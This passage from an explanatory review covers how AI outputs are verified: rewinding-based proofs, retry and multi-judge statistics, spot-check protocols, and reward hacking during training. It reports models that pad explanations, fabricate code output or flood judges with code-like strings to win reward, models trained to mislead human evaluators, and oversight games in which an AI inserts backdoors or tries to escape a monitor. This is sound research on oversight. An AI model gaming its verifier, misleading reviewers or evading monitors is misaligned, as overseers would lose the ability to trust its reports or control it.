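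2. The verifier saves the producer's state. The producer does not send the record, which may be enormous.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the encoded record, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The producer never knows what else the verifier has asked, so it cannot adapt its answers and might as well have fixed the whole record in advance.
4. From a small number of symbols, the verifier checks that the recorded steps follow from one another and lead to the claimed result. This takes several rounds, and the producer prepares further encoded material along the way, which the verifier reads in the same manner.
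5. The verifier picks some of the recorded oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers, and puts the same questions to the real oracle.
6. It accepts the result only if every check succeeds.

Rewinding replaces the short code in Chen's method, so the guarantee does not depend on cryptography and holds even against a producer with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography.

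Experiments tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that predicts the digit from only six pixels, with 59.4% accuracy. The computation ran the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from one picture and reported whether most of the predictions were a given digit. The largest version used 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets.

Working out that result directly takes 67 million oracle questions. The verifier typically needed 80, and across all the sizes tested, from 256 sets upwards, it needed about 76. The number hardly changed with size because it depends on how robust the result is. In a typical case, about 31% of the answers would have had to be false to change the result, so each random check had about a 31% chance of catching a liar. The chance that all 76 checks would miss is less than one in a trillion.

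The savings in time were smaller. For the largest computation, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, but for the smallest it took almost 7,000 times as long. The producer took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. In this test the oracle's answers came from a table prepared in advance, so each question took almost no time. With a slow or expensive oracle, such as a lawyer, asking fewer questions would matter far more.

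The experiment shows that the method runs and what resources it needs, but not that real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues deliberately chose 50 pictures that were robust. They also note that a verifier could have estimated this majority without a producer, by consulting the classifier about a similar number of random sets. The method is needed when later steps depend on earlier answers, which was not the case here. All the producers in the test were honest, so only the mathematical proof supports the claim that the method protects against dishonest ones.

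Rewinding fails if the producer has memory that the verifier does not restore. A model that can write to a file outside the saved state could record the first question, read it after being rewound, and adjust its next answer to fit. The verifier therefore has to control everything the model can write to and later read. A company can do this with a model on its own isolated machines, but someone who uses a model over the internet has to trust the owner's claim that it kept no memory of earlier questions. The theory also ignores the work of saving and restoring, which for a large model includes copying its state before every question.

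### Tasks without a description

All these single-producer methods require the verifier to have a description of the computation's steps, even if it is far too slow to carry them out. For the company's records, someone would have to specify which questions to ask about each document and how to combine the rulings into a verdict. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and ask whether anyone can design a method for tasks that people do not know how to do.

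Debate's theorems require somewhat less. They assume a procedure for checking a finished argument, with help from human judgment, but nobody has to know how to find the argument. A mathematician who wants a proof of an open conjecture already has such a procedure, because the rules for checking a proof do not depend on knowing how to find one. Someone who asks an AI which of two research programmes is more promising would first need people to agree on what counts as a good argument for either.

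## Deciding how many checks are enough

Most checks sometimes pass a wrong answer, so an overseer has to decide how much to trust a pass. That depends on the verifier and, as with GPT-5.4 and the basketball scores, on how often the answers being checked are right.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 200 of a producer's 1,000 answers are right. The verifier accepts 190 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so about 70% of the answers it accepts are right. On harder problems, perhaps only 20 of the 1,000 answers are right. The same verifier then accepts 19 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the answers it accepts are right.

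Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent on 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and they found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. The remaining 13, or 6.5%, solved the intended problem, though some of those solutions were already in the literature. The verifier was still useful, because the team could not have assessed answers to all 700 problems, but treating its approval as proof would have meant accepting a fundamentally flawed answer about two times in three.

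### Trying again until something passes

When a verifier rejects an answer, the overseer can keep asking for new ones until one passes. If 2% of the producer's answers to a problem are right, this takes about nine attempts on average. The answer that passes has only a 16% chance of being right, though that is much better than the 2% chance for an unchecked answer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the passing answer's chance of being right equals the share of all accepted answers that are right, so allowing more attempts cannot raise it.

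*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts as P × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s is the chance that an attempt passes and P is the share of passing attempts that are right. In the example, s is 11.7% and P is 16%, so the chance is about 2% after one attempt and 12% after ten, and it never exceeds 16%.

Retrying rejected problems can make the accepted answers less reliable overall. Suppose a producer always solves 20 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 80. After one attempt at each, the verifier accepts about 19 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 70% of the accepted answers are right. If the overseer keeps requesting new attempts until every problem has an accepted answer, there will be 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones.

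Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which programs were really correct. With more attempts, a growing share of the accepted programs were wrong, because the models solved the easy tasks quickly and only the hard ones were left. Stroebl and colleagues then counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong one that passed as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free, and when the loss was large enough, the best limit was zero.

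A stricter verifier raises the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose the overseer raises the pass mark so that the verifier accepts only 50% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. In the 2% case, about half of the accepted answers are then right, but getting an accepted answer takes about 50 attempts instead of nine. The overseer has to test the verifier at the pass mark they will use, since Dorner and colleagues show that two verifiers can perform identically at lenient pass marks and very differently at strict ones.

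Strictness also lowers the success rate when there is only one attempt. In tests on real software faults, Iyengar found that an agent with one attempt per fault repaired 32.5% of them, but only 25.1% when an AI verifier filtered its repairs.

A check's error rate on one model's work may not apply to another's. The share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed were still more likely to be correct if they came from stronger models, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs.

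### Adding a second check

Suppose the overseer passes the 117 accepted answers from the 2% case to a second verifier with the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first verifier's, it accepts about 18 of the 19 right answers and 10 of the 98 wrong ones, so about 65% of the answers it accepts are right. A third independent check would raise this to about 95%. But if the second verifier makes the same errors as the first, it accepts all 117 and the share of right answers stays at 16%.

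Panels of AI judges fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of k judges is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For its nine judges φ was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found shared behaviour within and across six model families.

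Whether more judges help depends on the task. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen AI judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On science questions, the majority accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. On competition mathematics, it accepted slightly more of both and barely changed the success rate, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight available judges. An extra check makes a pass stronger evidence that an answer is right only if it raises the ratio of the share of right answers accepted to the share of wrong answers accepted.

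A check that uses different evidence is more likely to catch an error that the other checks missed. *JuryProbe* (2026) tries to identify claims on which a panel's agreement is unreliable and sends those to be checked against sources. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that one extra vote matters only when a panel is closely divided, and cites a system that calls a logic solver when five models split three to two. Using the solver only for close votes saves effort, but it cannot catch an error that all five models share.

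### Spot checks

If an answer has many parts, the overseer can check a random sample of them, as in the method Chen and colleagues propose for legal rulings. Suppose an AI system has compiled a table of 2,000 figures from a company's records. The overseer wants to accept a table with no errors and reject one in which at least 5% of the figures are wrong.

If 5% of the figures in a table are wrong, a figure picked at random has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that 59 random figures are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So checking 59 random figures will find an error at least 95% of the time, whether the table has 2,000 figures or two million.

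Reviewers make mistakes when checking. Suppose a reviewer performs each check correctly 98% of the time, and each mistake on a correct figure makes it look wrong. If a single failed check means rejection, a table with no errors passes 59 checks only about 30% of the time (0.98⁵⁹). Doing fewer checks would reject fewer correct tables but also accept more flawed ones.

The reviewer can avoid much of this problem by rechecking any figure that fails. If the second check is independent of the first, a correct figure fails both only once in 2,500 times, and a table with no errors passes about 98% of the time. The reviewer will occasionally pass a real error on the second check, and so needs to check 61 figures instead of 59.

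A system that can try again, like NVIDIA's Olympiad entry, can reasonably reject a solution at the first reported error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies this rule to AI-written proofs. An AI checker reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and the system discards the proof as soon as the checker reports an error.

### Evidence that builds to a threshold

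The protocol that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 deals with both kinds of mistake, the producer's and the reviewer's. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a claim:

1. The overseer chooses the largest acceptable chance δ of accepting a false claim. The score starts at 1.
2. Before each check, the reviewer needs an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass it, allowing for the reviewer's own slips.
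3. If the check passes, the reviewer divides the score by that limit. If it fails, the reviewer rejects the claim.
4. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the time allowed for the review runs out first.

For the table, assume again that the reviewer looks at each figure once. A check exposes a bad table if it covers a wrong figure (at least a 5% chance) and the reviewer performs it correctly (a 98% chance). Together, these have at least a 4.9% chance, so a bad table passes at most 95.1% of the time. Each pass multiplies the score by about 1.05. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20, and reaching it takes 60 passes in a row.

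The guarantee holds even if the reviewer decides when to stop as the results come in. With an ordinary sampling plan, a lucky run can mislead a reviewer who keeps going until the evidence looks good enough. Here, when the claim is false, the score rises by 5% with a probability of at most 95.1% and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it does not grow. It behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or unfavourable, and a gambler who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

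A claim with a score of 20 can be much less than 95% likely to be true if true claims are rare. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 tables are perfect and the rest are at least 5% wrong. With a threshold of 20, a reviewer who looks at each figure once would accept about six of the perfect tables and up to 49 of the bad ones, so as few as 11% of the accepted tables might be perfect. When good tables are this rare, the reviewer needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 and a second look at each failure, the review would take 141 passes, and about 95% of the accepted tables would be perfect.

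The limit on false acceptances sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets the maximum. Sometimes no number satisfies both. For example, if the overseer wants to accept at least 90% of perfect tables, a reviewer who is right 98% of the time and looks only once can do at most five checks, but 60 are needed. Stronger checks allow a wider range. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each check exposes a false claim 80% of the time when done correctly, and any number from two to 11 keeps false acceptances to at most 10% and false rejections to at most 20%.

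Reviewers also want to follow up suspicious answers, not just draw parts at random. The protocol allows this if they reserve a fixed share of their questions for random checks, but only that share adds to the guaranteed evidence. This can make the review very long. For example, suppose a schedule must meet 100 requirements, a false claim might break only one of them, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. Reaching a threshold of 20 takes 332 passed checks if every question is random and 1,663 if one in five is. A correct schedule would have almost no chance of passing that many checks. Going through the 100 requirements once would be much less work.

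### Several small checks or one large one

A person who checks a whole answer at once may lose track of it, but dividing it into small checks gives them more chances to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues work out when dividing the answer is better.

In the example, a reviewer checks the product of two tables, each with 20 rows and 20 columns, and aims for at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. The reviewer can multiply the tables again or run five rounds of Freivalds' random test, which takes the same total effort. Multiplying again exposes any error if done perfectly, which the example assumes happens only 93.8% of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong product could therefore be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% target. Five rounds of the random test lower that limit to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time, meeting both targets. Four rounds would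 let through too many wrong products, and six would lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products below 90%.

The small checks work better only if each is easy enough to make up for the extra chances of failure and for receiving less effort. The difficulty ratings in this example are assumed, not measured in people. If the full multiplication were half as difficult as assumed, it would meet both targets too. An expert may also do better with one large check than a beginner would.

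Dividing an argument into steps can also fail when judges' opinions of individual steps vary too much. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but this variation made their combined verdict unreliable.

### Mixed results in simulations

Zhang and colleagues' experiments used AI models and no human participants. One model answered a question and defended its answer, and a second model questioned the first and decided whether to accept the answer. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the first model never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are harder still.

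| Producer and verifier | Questions | Right before review | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 76% | 67% | 15% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 77% | 54% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 96% | 57% | 3 of 8 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 19% | 25% | 32% | 15% |
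| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 42% | 73% | 37% | 59% |

The first two pairs picked out right answers well. The Gemini pair's comparable 97% is weaker evidence of good checking, because nearly all of its answers were right before the review. On the harder questions, Haiku's approval didn't help identify right answers. It accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the difficult claims.

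In another test on GPQA, they told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, and Haiku accepted 6% of them. Haiku accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. These figures cover only two ways of cheating, and a better one might succeed more often. The verifiers in the simulations had no prescribed checks or evidence threshold, so the results do not test the protocol's guarantee.

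### Who supplies the error limits

The guarantee depends on the upper limit in step 2, which must hold whatever the producer does. The mathematics does not provide this limit, so whoever designs the review has to derive it from the structure of the task, for example by drawing at random from a complete list of requirements that the producer cannot alter.

The reviewer could not use the 10% error rate in the first example to decide how many checks are enough, because it is an average over some collection of wrong answers. A producer that had learned which wrong answers the verifier accepts could pass every time. Repeating the check with the same verifier would then add no evidence that the answer is right, however many times it passed.

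The assumption that a bad table is at least 5% wrong also needs justification. It might be reasonable if the company's decision is robust in the sense Chen and colleagues use, but not for a proof that a single false step would invalidate. If such a proof had 200 steps, the reviewer would need 598 perfect checks for the same assurance, about three times the work of reading every step.

The designer must also justify the figure for the reviewer's accuracy. An average from a trial with volunteers is not enough, because a dishonest producer can present accurate replies in a way that makes the reviewer more likely to make mistakes. To promise that true claims will usually pass, the designer also needs a figure for how reliably an honest producer answers the questions. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring these figures in human reviews to future studies.

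The 5% limit applies to one review of one fixed claim. If the producer revises a rejected answer and resubmits it, a new review begins, with another 5% risk. A producer that submits 14 wrong answers in turn could have a better than even chance of getting one accepted. An overseer who expects up to ten submissions can keep the total risk below 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 200, which limits the risk for each submission to 0.5%.

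## When outputs are trained to pass the check

Researchers at Meta built a benchmark called Gaia2, in which AI agents carry out errands on a simulated smartphone, such as working out which city most of the user's friends live in. A verifier compares each agent's actions with a human-written solution. It applies exact rules to details such as which email the agent answered and uses a language model to judge free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) reports that an agent trained with the verifier's verdict as its reward learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex strings that resembled code. These answers gave the user no information, but they overwhelmed the judging model, which accepted them. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

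In a test on 450 human-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the Gaia2 verifier accepted were correct. But the runs came from agents built on various existing models, so the figure does not show how accurate the verifier would be on runs from an agent trained to pass it.

Suppose a verifier has a false acceptance rate of 0.1% on ordinary answers, because it accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. In training, the producer gets the full reward whenever it writes the phrase, so the phrase becomes more common. Once every answer contains it, the verifier accepts every wrong answer, even though nobody has changed the verifier. This is **reward hacking**, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to reward.

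### A model of verifier errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers in training, starts from two error rates: ρ+, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and ρ−, the share of right answers it rejects. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the average reward is 1 − ρ− for right answers and ρ+ for wrong answers. The difference is J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

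In a common training method, the producer attempts each problem several times, and the procedure reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. Only differences in reward matter, so J measures how much the producer can learn. For example, if ρ+ is 0.1 and ρ− is 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. When half the attempts are right, the average is 0.45, so right answers come out 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect verifier these distances would be 0.5, so the signal is 70% as strong. (Many versions of the method also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the strength again.)

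If ρ+ and ρ− are both 0.5, J is 0 and the verdicts carry no information. If ρ+ is 0.7 and ρ− is 0.6, J is −0.3, and training reinforces wrong answers.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how training changes p, the producer's probability of giving a wrong answer. In this simplified model, p changes at the rate −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)², where η is the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the rewards. The other quantities are never negative, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and noise only makes this take longer. The exception is when p is 1, where the rate is zero because a producer that never solves a problem has no right answers to reinforce.

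Real training stops long before it reaches its eventual outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that in programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, a model trained with an error-free checker scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. False acceptances therefore did somewhat more harm than false rejections at the same J.

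### How much random error training can tolerate

Several experiments support the view that training can tolerate a lot of noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. For each group of attempts at a problem, they reversed all the test results with a fixed probability. The model scored 89 out of 100 without noise. Its score stayed within one point of that at probabilities up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. With so few runs, the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

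Reversing a whole group with probability 20% multiplies the expected signal by 0.6 (1 − 2 × 0.2), but the attempts in most groups are still ranked correctly. Reversing single attempts distorts the comparison within groups, and at a rate of only 10% it lowered the model's best score from 90.0 to 86.4.

Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training tolerated even more verifier error. A model that began at 4.8% on a mathematics benchmark reached 72.0% even though the verifier reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But a model from another family collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

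Scores can rise even when rewards are random, so a developer who sees only the improvement might mistakenly conclude that the verifier is good. Random rewards raised one mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families, and researchers disagree about the cause. Training may have amplified useful habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark's questions before.

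In the main experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the errors were new each time, so the producer could not learn to cause them. They also tried replacing the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The producer's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each verifier was used in only one run, and the two differed in both the kind and number of errors they made.

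### Errors that a producer can learn

A checker's errors are random if their likelihood depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. A producer cannot learn to cause random errors, but it may learn to cause or avoid systematic ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of verifier error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two small models they trained solved about 20% of the sums at first and about 90% after training with a correct verifier. Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

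Systematic false rejections also caused delays. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both then improved at the sums.

Systematic false acceptances did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model could begin with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, but to earn the reward for "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and whether answers that show it are better or worse than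 average.

The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every answer, and the models stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept close wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It now accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, probably because training pushed them to miss consistently in one direction.

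A systematic error does this kind of harm only if the producer finds it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. In contrast, some language models used as judges will approve an answer that is just a single colon, which any producer can write.

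### Giving an exact verifier realistic faults

Outside mathematics and code, researchers can rarely measure how far a verifier's score is from the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where this is possible, which is explaining the decisions of an access policy. The policy is a program that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to go through them all and determine exactly which features settled each decision. A model had to name those features, and an exact verifier scored its explanations from 0 to 1.

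The researchers then built seven kinds of verifier, each with a fault that a real one might have, and trained a model against each. The model scored 0.73 before this training. The table gives its true score afterwards on policies it had not seen, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Worked from a policy with one rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
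| Could not tell some similar features apart | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Relied on a language model to read the explanation | 0.87 |
| Misread each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misread each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Checked only that no important feature was missing | 0.69 |
| Checked only that the named features were enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |

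The last two verifiers did not penalize naming irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation named eight features when three had determined the decision. In the first run against the last verifier, that verifier's own score on the unseen policies reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. The model nearly always got the decision right, so on 137 of the 150 training steps, all the attempts in a group earned the same reward and the model had no difference to learn from.

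Random misreading at high rates did as much damage as padding. With ten features, misreading each one 15% of the time affects about 80% of explanations, so a 15% misreading rate is far noisier than reversing 15% of verdicts. But the noisy verifiers gave low scores, which would have warned a developer that something was wrong, while the padded explanations got excellent scores.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times with other software, models and settings. The faulty verifier led to a lower true score than the exact one every time, and the gap was clear in seven of the ten. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, much smaller than the 0.22 in the original runs, and they could not explain why it had shrunk.

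### When the score rises and correctness falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one scoring model as the truth and optimised outputs against imperfect copies of it. As the outputs moved further from the original model's, the true score rose and then fell while the copies' scores kept improving, an effect called overoptimisation. It happened both in reinforcement learning and when they drew many outputs and kept the one a copy scored highest. Larger producers did better overall but overoptimised by about the same amount. Penalising the producer for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the point where the true score starts to fall as depending on how many human comparisons went into the imperfect score.

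In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are right is p × (1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60% to 80% during training while q rises from 20% to 50%. The verifier's score improves by 20 points, but the share of right answers falls from 48% to 40%. In general, the share of right answers falls whenever p times the rate of increase of q is greater than (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

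q can grow for two reasons. Wrong answers that pass the check contribute to each training update, and contribute more as they become more common. An update that makes right answers more likely can also make these wrong answers more likely, sometimes by a larger amount, if the two share features. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

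Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, even though it contains every question, answer and verdict. The verdicts, and so the record, would be the same whether all the accepted answers were right or half of them were wrong. More records from the same verifier would not help. Someone who recognizes an answer as nonsense can detect the problem, but only by using knowledge that is not in the verdicts.

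They demonstrated this with a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule. The verifier looked only at the last two digits, and each question came with a hint that had the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this hack easy to learn, since 30% of the examples in the model's preparatory training were hacks.

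### When the verifier is a person

People can also approve wrong answers, and training on their approval could make this more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two small open models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and was rewarded by a model trained to imitate human judgements. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the quick tests people tend to run.

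People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment. For programs, it rose by 18 points. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

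Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products. But the 2024 figures do not reliably measure how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

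### Signs and remedies

The clearest warning that a model is hacking its verifier is a verifier score that keeps rising while independently checked correctness does not. Developers can measure correctness by having an expert periodically audit a random sample of accepted outputs. If 5% of accepted outputs are hacks, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

It matters whether the verifier scores too high or too low, because a verifier that is too harsh can still teach the model. In the access-policy experiment, the verifier with a missing rule gave training scores of about 0.5 to 0.6 when the model's true score was above 0.8, but it still ranked explanations well enough for the model to learn. An audit misses any error that the auditor would also make.

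Some hacks are obvious to anyone who reads the outputs. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a producer's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted them. Padding is harder to notice, since a padded explanation looks thorough.

Developers can also test the verifier before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave their verifiers pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse one. The verifier that checked only the decision preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers also recorded whether each verifier tended to overrate explanations, because those that did caused more damage at the same rate of ranking errors. This test requires examples of known quality, including examples of the kind of output that training will produce.

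Another safeguard is a second verifier that developers keep out of training and use only to measure progress. It may catch a hack that works only on the first verifier, but not one that exploits a weakness both verifiers share. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the producer's outputs also fooled the judge the researchers used as their standard of truth. A held-out verifier also loses its independence if developers keep choosing whichever training run it scores highest.

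Once developers find a hack, they can repair the verifier, as the Gaia2 team did, but other hacks may remain. In one study in the review, researchers retrained a judge on strings known to fool it. The average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. Exact checks can also need repairs, as the flaw in Lean's kernel showed. Only seven of the studies tested defences against hacks during training, and each used a single task or a few models.

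Audits can also correct the producer during training. Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten mostly restored progress where training had levelled off, but it took one step in two where training had collapsed. The models usually kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded, but learned to combine it with right answers.

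Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers to find wrong ones, and adjusted each update to make those wrong answers less likely. In the digit task, auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. Their mathematical guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the producer might use. A quarter was probably enough here because the hacks were so alike. All of these methods need a person or system that can tell which answers are right, and there may not be one for the hardest tasks.

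Reliable grounds for rejecting an answer are often easier to find than reliable grounds for accepting one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for a 4-billion-parameter model. On three programming benchmarks, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 21% to 65% of those that passed.

They therefore trained the model only to avoid rejected answers, without rewarding accepted ones. If every attempt at a problem failed, they skipped the problem, because the rejections didn't show what to do instead. They scored the model on how often at least one of 16 attempts was right, averaged over five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics. This training raised the score from 46.9% to 52.9%, while ordinary training on the same verdicts raised it to 48.9%. A larger model showed a similar gain.

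This method no longer rewards a hack directly, but it doesn't discourage wrong answers that pass the check. On the mathematics benchmark, the model caught only about one in eight of the wrong answers among its own solutions. Training against those rejections doesn't penalize the other seven, and errors like theirs can become more common as the producer learns to avoid the ones the verifier catches.

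## When the producer is more capable than the verifier

Some checks work equally well however capable the producer is. Each round of Freivalds' test has at least an even chance of detecting a wrong matrix product, whoever calculated it. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, although a more capable producer may be better at finding bugs in the kernel. Checks that rely on the verifier's own judgement are less robust. A beginner at chess can confirm that a grandmaster has delivered checkmate, but cannot tell whether a quiet move ten turns earlier was sound.

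### Guards and Houdinis

To measure how oversight changes with ability, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated it as a game between two AI players. The Houdini tries to get something past the Guard, and the Guard tries to stop it. Up to 14 language models played both roles in four games:

- **Mafia.** One player is secretly the Mafia (the Houdini) and eliminates a villager each night. The five villagers (the Guards) discuss and vote each day on whom to remove.
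- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard picks a winner.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output for one input of the Houdini's choice. The Guard must say whether the program has a backdoor.
- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the AI got out.

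The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is D points above the Guard's, the Guard should win with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)). That is 50% when their ratings are equal and about 9% when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. Each model got separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

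They expected skill in a role to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, rise in a straight line as the model improves, and flatten again once further improvement no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this three-part curve. For the four oversight games, they fitted whichever parts of the curve the data supported.

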